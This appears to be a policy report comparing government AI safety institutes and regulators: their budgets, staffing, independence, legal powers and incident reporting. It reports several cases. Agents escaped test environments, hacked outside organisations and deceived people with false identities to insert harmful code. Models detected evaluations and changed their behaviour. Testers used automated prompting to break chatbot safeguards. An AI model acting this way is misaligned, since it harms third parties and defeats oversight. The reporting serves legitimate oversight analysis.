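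COVID-19 gave researchers far more data because it affected nearly every country. But it was a single pandemic, caused by a virus that mainly killed older people, and a score that predicted its effects might fail in a pandemic that mainly killed children. Researchers have no comparable series of past cases for catastrophic AI accidents.

One way around the problem is to measure something more common than a disaster, but many of these measures, including reports of harm, also suffer from detection bias. The share of medicines that fail a laboratory test depends on which ones the regulator picks, so an authority that targets suspicious sellers will find more failures than one that samples at random. *Rapid screening of ethylene glycol and diethylene glycol in raw materials* notes that substandard products are often difficult to detect where regulators lack resources. Review times are easier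 to compare, but a fast decision is not necessarily a safe one.

A fairer test of WHO's levels would have one outside laboratory buy medicines at random from shops in several countries and test them, before and after some of those countries reached level 3. Comparing each country with its own past would remove much of the effect of wealth, and using one laboratory would remove differences in how well countries detect bad medicines. Countries in Africa have reached level 3 in different years, so those still preparing for an assessment could serve as the comparison. The test would take several years and reveal little about rare poisonings, but it would show whether fewer bad medicines are on sale after a country moves up. A similar test for AI safety bodies would give several of them the same model with deliberately hidden flaws and check whether those with higher scores find more of the flaws.

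## What staff, money and independence do government AI safety bodies have?

The British AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. Its American counterpart is receiving about US$10 million in 2026 and has no permanent director. Both bodies moved closer to their head of government during 2026. The British institute can test new models only if their developers agree. The EU AI Office has legal powers, but it shares enforcement with national authorities that each member state must staff and fund.

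### The British and American bodies

| | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | November 2023 | November 2023 |
| Names so far | Two | Three |
| Place in government | Cabinet Office since July 2026, technology department before that | Commerce Department, with staff reporting to the White House |
| Legal position | Research body with no statutory power to demand models | In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill to put it into law |
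| Annual budget | £66 million (about US$88 million) | About US$10 million in 2026 |
| Leadership in November 2026 | Two directors | No permanent leader |

The AI Security Institute publishes its budget and technical staff numbers on its website, where it also lists priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing power. The American budget figure comes from The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), which describes the British institute as one of the largest and best-funded government efforts of its kind.

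According to the article, four of the British staff spent a day in May trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When it refused their direct questions, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually gave them a list of materials and a recipe. The same team also broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and got hacking tips from it in about six hours. The team tells developers what it finds so that they can fix the problem. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, according to the newspaper.

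The American centre's work is much less visible. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) calls it a "tiny" division and reports that it has stopped publishing its research. A government that wanted to rely on its tests would therefore have little recent work to judge it by. The British institute still publishes, though it also keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies.

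### Why budgets and headcounts are hard to compare

The British institute has about nine times as much money a year as the American centre, at £66 million against US$10 million. The New York Times compares the American figure with £360 million of backing for the British institute, which makes the gap look like almost fifty to one. However, the American figure covers a single year, while £360 million would last the British institute about five and a half years at £66 million a year.

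In October 2026 the British government announced an extra £120 million for the institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The announcement doesn't give a spending period, so the effect on the institute's annual budget is unclear. The money would nearly triple the budget if it were all spent in one year, or raise it by 45% if spread over four years.

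Budgets can also include money that a body passes on to others. The AI Security Institute says it can mobilise more than £15 million in research grants. Its largest grant programme, the Alignment Project, pays outside researchers to study how to make AI systems behave as intended. In February 2026 the institute announced the first 60 projects and said new partners had brought the programme's total funding to £27 million. Adding that sum to the institute's budget would count the partners' money as its own.

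Salaries account for a fairly small part of the £66 million budget. Staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year. If 100 people earned the maximum, their pay would total £14.5 million, or 22% of the budget. Pensions, managers and non-technical staff would add to that, but a large share of the budget probably goes on other things, such as grants, computing and contractors. Two bodies with equal budgets could therefore have very different numbers of people able to test a model.

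The headcounts conflict. The New York Times reports roughly 100 employees in total, while the institute claims more than 100 technical staff and lists its policy, operations and strategy teams separately. Another page on its website says "over 30" technical staff, which is presumably an old figure.

Secondees, people on loan from another organisation, also make headcounts hard to compare. Some of the British institute's staff came from the intelligence agencies. If people on loan stay on the lender's payroll, one institute may count them as staff and another may not. Part-time work causes a similar problem. Until September 2026, Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, and the government described both roles as full-time. A headcount would include her as one member of staff, although she also worked for Downing Street.

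Computing power is even harder to put in a table. The £1.5 billion is the value of national facilities to which the institute has priority access, not its annual spending or the value of equipment it owns. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that a national supercomputer's access rules, not its number of chips, show who can use it. Japan's ABCI 3.0, for example, has 6,128 advanced Nvidia processors and opened to users in January 2025. The machine is useful for Japanese AI research, but those facts do not show how much time a government tester could get on it.

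An AI version of WHO's optional questions about budget and staff would have to be more precise. It could cover how much a body spent on its own testing last year and how many of its staff, whether paid by the body or on loan, can run tests.

### Institutes and industrial policy in other countries

Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed institutes similar to the British one, according to The New York Times. Australia's, the newest, opened in 2026, after Leung travelled there in 2025 to meet government leaders. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count ten countries with such organisations, not including Britain. The total depends on how closely an organisation must resemble the British one to be counted.

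These institutes work under very different laws. Prabhakar and colleagues describe the position in August 2026:

- Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, without penalties for companies.
- Singapore makes extensive use of guidance for industry that is not legally binding.
- South Korea has a comprehensive AI law, which it combines with policies to develop the industry.
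- India has a data protection law and is still working out how to govern AI.

A national AI law doesn't necessarily give the country's institute any powers, since the law may assign them to a ministry or another regulator.

National AI budgets are an even poorer guide to safety work. Singapore has committed S$1 billion over five years to AI and another S$150 million to help businesses get computing power. These sums pay for industrial policy, so they are not comparable with the British institute's budget, which pays for safety testing. One organisation can also do both, which makes it hard to tell from its total budget how much it spends on safety.

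Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that the British institute help British companies that test and check AI systems become trusted suppliers, and that it help set the requirements for government contracts. This sector, known as AI assurance, already has 12,500 jobs in Britain and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that their proposals would go beyond the institute's present role as a security research body and would need a political decision.

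The proposal makes some sense because the institute already has expertise and software that smaller testing companies could use. But if the institute had to make those companies successful, it would have a reason to overlook their faults. WHO's independence requirement, RS02.04, is meant to prevent this kind of conflict.

### Pay and recruitment from developers

The people best able to test advanced models can usually earn far more by building them. Many of the British institute's staff turned down pay packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies, and some describe their time in government as a "tour of duty". Such staff may be highly motivated, but when they leave, the institute has to find replacements at the same salary.

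GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports a concern that the civil service's name-blind recruitment and standard interview panels, though well-intentioned, can make it hard to identify people with rare technical skills. The institute has tried "class approvals", which let it hire specialists faster while keeping interviews and oversight.

Several leaders came from the companies whose models the institute tests. Leung used to lead a governance team at OpenAI. The chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and the research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. An institute would struggle to understand the models without such people, but former employees may own shares in their old company, have friends there, or hope to go back.

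Shares are the easiest of these conflicts to deal with. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. Anthropic was worth about US$4 billion at the beginning of 2023, and by May 2026 The New York Times reported that it could soon be worth US$900 billion. The sale cost Hogarth a great deal of money. An assessor could confirm the sale from records, but would find it much harder to check whether a tester hopes to work for a developer in two years.

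Another British public body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research, faced a dispute when its chair took a job at an AI company. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, joined Anthropic in 2026 and intended to stay on as ARIA's chair. In the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest". She asked the government what assessment it had made before agreeing, and what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching the company.

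ARIA does not test models, so the case is not evidence against the AI Security Institute. It could become relevant if the institute works with ARIA on research into verifying AI systems and tracing what AI agents do, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest. The institute would then need to know who at ARIA could see its plans.

### Testing by consent

The British institute's access to models has been both its greatest advantage and its main weakness. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The institute was the only government organisation outside the United States given access for safety testing. It published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely.

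Five months later the arrangement broke down. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, Politico reported in September that the White House had asked leading developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, noted that Anthropic had twice in a month declined to submit a model for testing. The institute regained access after 17 days.

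The 17-day gap mattered because the institute's tests are most useful before a model goes on sale. If the request had stayed in force, the British reviewers' start date would have depended on how quickly American reviewers worked. The institute had the same staff, money and computers throughout, so an assessment of those inputs alone would have missed the problem.

British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took a similar view of the arrangement in their report *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. They praised the institute's work but listed the lack of statutory powers over access to models as one of ten gaps in British AI safety policy. They warned that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

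Even with access to a model, testers may not learn how its developer made it. The institute claims on its website to have "privileged access" to companies' "development approaches", but the New York Times reports that the institute's researchers do not receive information about how the top models are trained and created. Both could be true if companies explain their general methods but not the details. An assessor would have to read the institute's agreements with them to find out.

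The British government also accepts help from the same companies. The October package includes £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic are supporting the lab with up to £200 million in credits for their models. The lab is separate from the institute and the gift is not improper, but ministers may be slower to confront companies that supply so much of what the lab needs.

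### Political control

A body that exists by ministerial decision can change quickly. The British institute began under Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, and has continued under two Labour prime ministers, Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham. Its name, department and leadership have all changed since February 2025, although its budget and staff make it look secure.

Kyle (2025), as technology secretary, told Parliament that "Security" in the institute's new name better reflected its focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. On 22 July 2026, the government announced that it was breaking up the technology department. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, along with responsibility for AI strategy and for getting the public sector to use AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

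This puts the institute close to the centre of power, and its directors can reach the Prime Minister. de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote to him directly at the end of November in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. But it also makes one department responsible for both testing AI and encouraging civil servants to use it. WHO sees a similar risk where a health ministry both regulates and buys medicines. The conflict is not new, since Britain's old technology department had the same duties.

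Leung's two jobs made her responsible for both of these aims. When she stepped back from both jobs at the end of September for personal reasons, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, credited her with building up the institute and establishing AI Growth Zones across the country. She will continue to advise the government on AI security, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Having a senior tester advise the Prime Minister helps the findings reach someone who can act on them. It also gives the tester a stake in the government's growth plans, which a worrying test result could disrupt.

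The American centre has been through more upheaval. In January 2025 the new administration revoked the previous president's order on AI safety and issued one that emphasised American leadership and fewer barriers to developing AI. The centre lost "safety" from its name that year. In about April 2026 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, invited two White House officials to help manage it: Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

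The centre's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported that Arvind Raman would take over temporarily. Raman also runs the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the centre's parent agency within the Commerce Department. By October the centre had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). That month the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information.

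In the same month, President Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, the Washington Examiner reported. Reuters reported that the centre's officials report to Kratsios and Cairncross, and did not place them under Clayton, so its account does not suggest that the task force has absorbed the centre, despite their similar names. At least three senior officials outside the Commerce Department now have a part in federal AI policy, and an assessor would first have to establish which of them can overrule a test result.

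Congress could make the centre more stable by putting it into law. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would do this and authorise funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A committee vote is an early step, and Congress normally has to provide the money in a separate law. A statute would make the centre harder to abolish or rename, but the president's appointees could still decide who runs it and what it publishes.

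### The EU AI Office and the Article 70 reports

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, and its main duties come from the AI Act. No single politician can remove those duties, because changing the Act requires the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. That process is slower than a decision by a British prime minister, but the EU used it in 2026 to postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

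Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that governments are struggling to provide the technical expertise and money needed to supervise AI agents, which are systems that pursue complex goals with little human oversight. The EU AI Act divides enforcement between the AI Office and national market surveillance authorities, and Gardhouse and colleagues think agents make that division harder to apply. For example, a company in one country might build an agent on another company's general-purpose model. Different authorities could then be responsible for the model and the agent, and each would need staff who understand how the agent works.

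Recruitment is therefore a problem for both the AI Office and the national authorities. Enlarging the Office's safety unit would help with general-purpose models but would not give a small member state staff to examine finished products. The Office and the national authorities may also compete for the same few specialists, who could earn more at a developer.

Article 70 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires each member state to give its national authorities adequate money, staff and infrastructure. The authorities must have enough permanently available staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, data, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and safety risks. Member states had to report to the Commission on these resources, and assess whether they are adequate, by 2 August 2025 and must do so again every two years. The Commission passes the reports to the European Artificial Intelligence Board,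 where the member states are represented, which discusses them and may make recommendations.

Article 70's reporting duty is the closest the AI Act comes to the self-assessment stage of WHO's benchmarking, and it has the advantage of being compulsory, which WHO's process is not. It lacks most of WHO's later steps, since Article 70 does not set a scoring scale, require outside assessors to check the evidence, or oblige anyone to publish the results. It also does not specify how to count a person who spends one day a week on AI and the rest on toys or machinery. Two countries could both report ten staff when one has ten full-time AI specialists and the other has ten product inspectors who have taken an AI course.

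A government judging its own spending also has a reason to call it adequate, because calling it inadequate would mean admitting that it is breaking the law. The reports would be much more useful if they all used the same definition of technical staff and separated spending on AI supervision from the rest of each authority's budget. The next ones are due by 2 August 2027, four months before the first of the postponed rules for high-risk systems takes effect.

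## What can AI safety bodies compel, inspect and learn after release?

The European Union has some of the broadest legal powers over companies that develop general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and go into many products. Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models and order changes, with fines for companies that refuse. By late November, the only reported formal use of these powers was to request information. The British and American testing bodies still depend on developers' consent. Once a model is on sale, the EU and California require developers to report serious harm, but not near misses.

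### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the AI Act covers any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Developers have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office could only discuss compliance. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the office's new powers as a series of increasingly severe steps. The conditions below come from *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* in the online edition of the Act (European Commission).

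| Power | When the Commission may use it | What it can require |
|---|---|---|
| Information (Article 91) | To check whether a developer complies | Technical documents, summaries of training data, safety reports |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | When that information is insufficient, or to investigate large-scale risks | Access to the model, including its source code |
| Measures (Article 93) | When "necessary and appropriate" | Compliance, safeguards, or restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model |
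| Fines (Article 101) | After an intentional or negligent breach | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €300 million. Article 101 has a single maximum for all breaches, although Christoph gives a lower one for refusing information or access, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million.

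The word "access" could mean as little as an ordinary customer account, so in July the European Commission issued evaluation rules that specify what it can ask for. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can ask for the model's weights (the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its behaviour), the computers that run it, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the developer might learn from the logs which weaknesses the evaluators were looking for.

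The AI Office's legal powers to evaluate models go well beyond the access the British institute gets by agreement. But the British institute has tested many models, and nobody has reported a compulsory evaluation by the AI Office.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the expert has had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to the choice. These checks are stricter than those in most voluntary testing, but they may be hard to satisfy. Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models, and developers are the obvious customers for those who are.

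The Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if it has initial evidence of a breach and sees an urgent risk of serious damage. In ordinary cases, it must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

### Inspections under the Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act in force since 27 July 2026, gave the AI Office a second set of powers. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, these powers cover AI systems, meaning finished products, rather than the models inside them. The Office is now the only supervisor of most systems, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It also supervises AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities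 supervise most other systems.

For the systems it supervises, the Office can send inspectors to a company's premises. They may examine and copy records, question staff, and seal rooms and files for as long as the inspection requires. If a company obstructs them, the national authority must help, with the police if necessary. The Office can also order a company to explain its system and to keep relevant data. For each day a company refuses to cooperate, it can face a penalty payment of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

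These powers resemble those of a medicines inspector, but they have two limits. First, the premises must be in the EU, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do much of their development in the United States. Second, the inspections are for checking compliance with the rules for AI systems, such as the ban on manipulative systems and the duty to tell users that they are talking to a machine. A developer's duties to assess and reduce its model's large-scale risks fall under separate rules for models, which give the Commission access to the model but no explicit right to enter a building.

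The amendment also lets the Office recover the cost of an investigation from a company that broke the rules, and requires it to publish its decisions on breaches, including the company's name and any penalty. A national authority that suspects a breach by a company under the Office's supervision can ask the Office to act. The Office has up to four months to reply, which is a long time for a product that its developer may update every few weeks.

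### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the companies but said the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

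In October the press named two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, links the requests to incidents during the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both developers had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered these insufficient. It asked about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. It is unclear from the press accounts whether these requests were the August letters or a second round.

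The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Omnibus's rules for AI systems, a company does not have to answer a simple request but can be fined for a misleading answer. Article 101, which covers models, makes no exception for simple requests and allows a fine for failing to comply with a request. The courts could therefore have to decide whether a developer can be fined for ignoring one of these letters.

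A larger legal question is whether the Act covers the summer's incidents at all, and lawyers disagree, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market is a likely difficulty, because at least the OpenAI incident began in a testing environment. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into another company's computers is plainly acting outside the test environment.

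The European Commission seems more likely to send further letters than to impose fines in the near future. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where discussion is not enough. This approach has a precedent in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Christoph notes that the Commission opened cases against several large platforms soon after their duties began, but imposed no fines in the first year. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still described the Commission as questioning OpenAI and Anthropic.

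An assessor could easily confirm that the EU's powers exist, but four months of letters are too little evidence to judge how well the AI Office uses those powers.

### South Korea, China and the United States

| | Getting information | Testing models | Stopping a model | Largest fine under its AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Can demand it | Can demand access | Can restrict, withdraw or recall it | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
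| South Korea | Can demand it when it suspects a breach | Developers assess their own risks | Can order a company to stop or correct a breach | 30 million won (about US$20,000) |
| China | Can demand it | Companies test before filing | Can suspend a service | Depends on other laws |
| United States (federal) | Can subpoena it under consumer law | By agreement | No power specific to AI models | None |
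| United Kingdom | By agreement | By agreement | No power specific to AI models | None |

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of the most heavily trained models, those that used at least 10²⁶ calculations, must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and send the results to the science ministry. If the ministry suspects a breach, it can demand documents, investigate and order the company to stop. The fines are so small that a company able to afford training such a model could ignore them, and the government promised not to impose any for at least the first year. South Korea would still score nearly full marks on a checklist of legal powers.

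Under China's 2023 rules on generative AI, a public service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before launch. Inspectors can ask where the training data came from and how workers labelled it. For the assessment, a 2024 technical document, TC260-003, required companies to write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of a sample of the answers had to be acceptable. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the national filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China.

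Of the five systems, this is the most like a medicine's marketing authorisation. But many of the 31 risks concern the content of answers, including political content the government forbids. A service could pass because it refuses to discuss banned subjects, and passing would then be little evidence of whether it could help someone attack a power grid.

In the United States, the federal centre that tests models cannot compel developers to take part. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices of every kind, has instead used its legal powers to demand information from them. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month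 it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

A consumer-protection agency can examine whether a company kept its public promises about safety, but it has no technical standard for how safe a model should be and cannot require approval before release. The EU has similarly used general laws. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act into the social network X over sexual images made with its AI tool Grok (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

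The FDA has much stronger powers over AI software that counts as a medical device. Such software needs the agency's authorisation, and the agency can later order changes or withdraw it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) reports that the FDA had authorised more than 1,250 AI devices by early 2025, about three-quarters of them in radiology. Most do a single narrow task, and none used generative AI. An assessment of American AI oversight limited to the testing centre would therefore miss the agencies that can compel companies to act.

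Most other governments have given their testers no such powers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 places with large markets or political influence but no developer of the most advanced models. Outside the EU, none imposed binding evaluation duties on model developers, though the study treats risk assessment separately. Almost none of the evaluation bodies it found had the power to act on their own results.

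### Testing a model and inspecting a developer

AI safety institutes mostly test models, which is closer to testing a batch of tablets in a laboratory than to inspecting the factory that made them. An inspection would examine the organisation that built the model.

| | Model test | Inspection of the developer |
|---|---|---|
| What the examiner looks at | The model's behaviour under chosen conditions | Premises, security, records and internal controls |
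| Typical question | Can this model help someone carry out a cyberattack? | Could a thief copy the model? Did the company run the tests it reported? |
| Evidence | Transcripts and success rates | Access logs, test files, interviews with staff |
| What the examiner may miss | Behaviour that the tests did not provoke | Dangerous abilities that nobody has measured |

Both examine a sample, describe the situation on particular dates, and need skilled examiners with no stake in the result. In either case, the company may know what to expect and prepare for it.

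One advantage of testing is that a second team can repeat it on the same model, while a factory may have been cleaned before the next inspector arrives. But Rost writes that recent models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour, and that full access to their weights and training records does not solve the problem. Drug testing does not have this problem, because a tablet's chemistry does not change when it enters a laboratory. Rost was the only person to rate the study's six forms of AI oversight and presents the broader conclusions as hypotheses, but this difficulty affects anyone who tests advanced models.

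Test results also depend heavily on the settings used. Evaluators often switch off a model's safeguards to find the most it can do, but the results are then a poor guide to what an ordinary customer could do with the product. Testing only the version on sale, however, would miss what someone who stole the weights could do with them.

The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic illustrate why developers need inspections as well as product tests. A test of the finished product might never have revealed that an agent could get out of the company's own testing environment. An inspector might have spotted the danger by asking how the company isolated its agents, who monitored them and what would trigger an alarm. The AI Office also asks about security and monitoring, but it does so by letter and has to rely on the company's written answers unless it follows them up.

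The findings of a one-off inspection can quickly go out of date, because staff can change a security setting the next day. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that occasional oversight does not equip regulators to supervise AI agents or intervene in their actions. An inspector could partly compensate by checking whether the company monitors its agents continuously and how it handled past alerts, much as WHO's assessors follow case files.

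### The British institute's own incident

In July 2026 the British AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that agents it had asked to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network had acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to try to persuade the reviewer to accept it. The reviewer refused, and AISI found no evidence of actual harm.

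The institute had given the agents access to the internet on purpose and, with the developers' permission, had turned off filters meant to prevent misuse. No agent broke out of its isolated computer. The report names several failures in how the institute ran the tests:

- It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.
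- Some instructions contained errors that led agents to believe they could not solve the task by permitted means.
- It did not tell the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their use of the internet.
- Nobody had set up monitoring to follow the tests as they ran.

The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and the institute's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July. Staff stopped the tests and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. They later contacted the people affected and planned an independent review with METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models. An assessor could reasonably rate the institute highly for its response and poorly for prevention.

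The faults can also distort the test results, because an agent that wrongly believes a task is impossible may give up and look less capable than it is, or may try something it would not otherwise have done. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%).

Those percentages do not support a ranking of the two models. One agent left accounts and other material online that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one long sequence. The institute cautions that it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or how far the agents believed they were acting in a fictional test.

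Medicines regulators have long checked the quality of their own laboratories, which is why the missing accreditation of Rwanda's laboratory counted against it. Model testers need the same scrutiny, perhaps more, because a badly run test of an agent can harm people outside the laboratory, whereas a badly run test of a medicine usually produces a wrong number. An assessor might have found warning signs by checking who approved internet access and on what grounds, but would have found none in AISI's staff numbers and budget.

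AISI is adding tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that agents can solve each task in the intended way. It is also reviewing past tests for similar behaviour it may have missed. It published all this voluntarily, and a less open institute might not have disclosed it.

### Who must report harm, and to whom

The law puts the duty to report problems mostly on the developer, because AI has no equivalent of the doctors and hospitals that report bad reactions to medicines. The EU's AI Act places a general reporting duty on developers of the most capable models, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets deadlines for meeting it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are among the code's signatories. California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations.

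| | AI Act, most capable models | Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The developer | Developers that signed | The developer; the public may also report |
| What counts | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights | The same, and serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer |
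| Deadline | "Without undue delay" | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Near misses | No duty | Only data linked to a serious incident | No general duty |
| Who receives it | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The same | California's Office of Emergency Services |
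| Public figures | No duty to publish | No duty to publish | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than US$1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A developer that breaks the law can face a civil penalty of up to US$1 million per violation.

In the EU, makers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will have a separate duty to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days and sooner for a death or a major disruption. This part of the EU's incident monitoring barely exists so far because the rules that define high-risk systems have been postponed. Reports about systems that the AI Office supervises will go to the Office, which must promptly pass the information to the authority in the country where the company or its representative is based.

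The AISI incident gave other testers a warning they could use immediately, but it may fall outside these definitions. Nobody died, and the institute found no damage of the kind the AI Act lists, so a developer in the same position might have had nothing to report under the Act. SB 53's deception category would probably not have applied either, because it covers a model that deceives its own developer outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and these agents deceived strangers during a test.

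Near misses matter because serious accidents are rare, and because an event that looks trivial on its own may turn out to be recurring. A medicines regulator looks for such patterns when it searches its reports for signals. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of SB 53 with the AI Act that found no duty to report near misses, no way to combine related incidents that are each too small to report alone, and no way to raise the alarm on the grounds that a harm would be irreversible.

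Companies can still report more than the minimum. Euractiv reported in August that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act. The Code has a separate category for cybersecurity breaches, which makes such reports more likely than they would be under the Act's list of harms alone.

The AI Office can also hear from people other than developers. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a complaint form for the public and a secure channel for whistleblowers. Businesses that build products on someone else's model may notice a fault before the developer does, and they have a separate channel, described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). But all these channels are voluntary, and a hospital or bank harmed by a general-purpose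 model has no general duty under the AI Act to tell the AI Office.

### Incident databases built from the news

Because official reports are mostly confidential, researchers count publicly reported incidents. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that relies largely on press reports, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which collects news articles automatically, shows a sharper rise since January 2025. Schwab and colleagues treat both as incomplete evidence of an upward trend.

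The 55% increase in one year may reflect more harm, more use of AI or more journalists writing about it. The database does not adjust for the number of people using AI, so it cannot show whether AI became more dangerous per user. Like COVID-19 statistics, it is also distorted by uneven detection. A fraud reported in an American newspaper is much more likely to appear than one in a country with few technology reporters. The database will also usually miss a dangerous failure that a company fixed in private.

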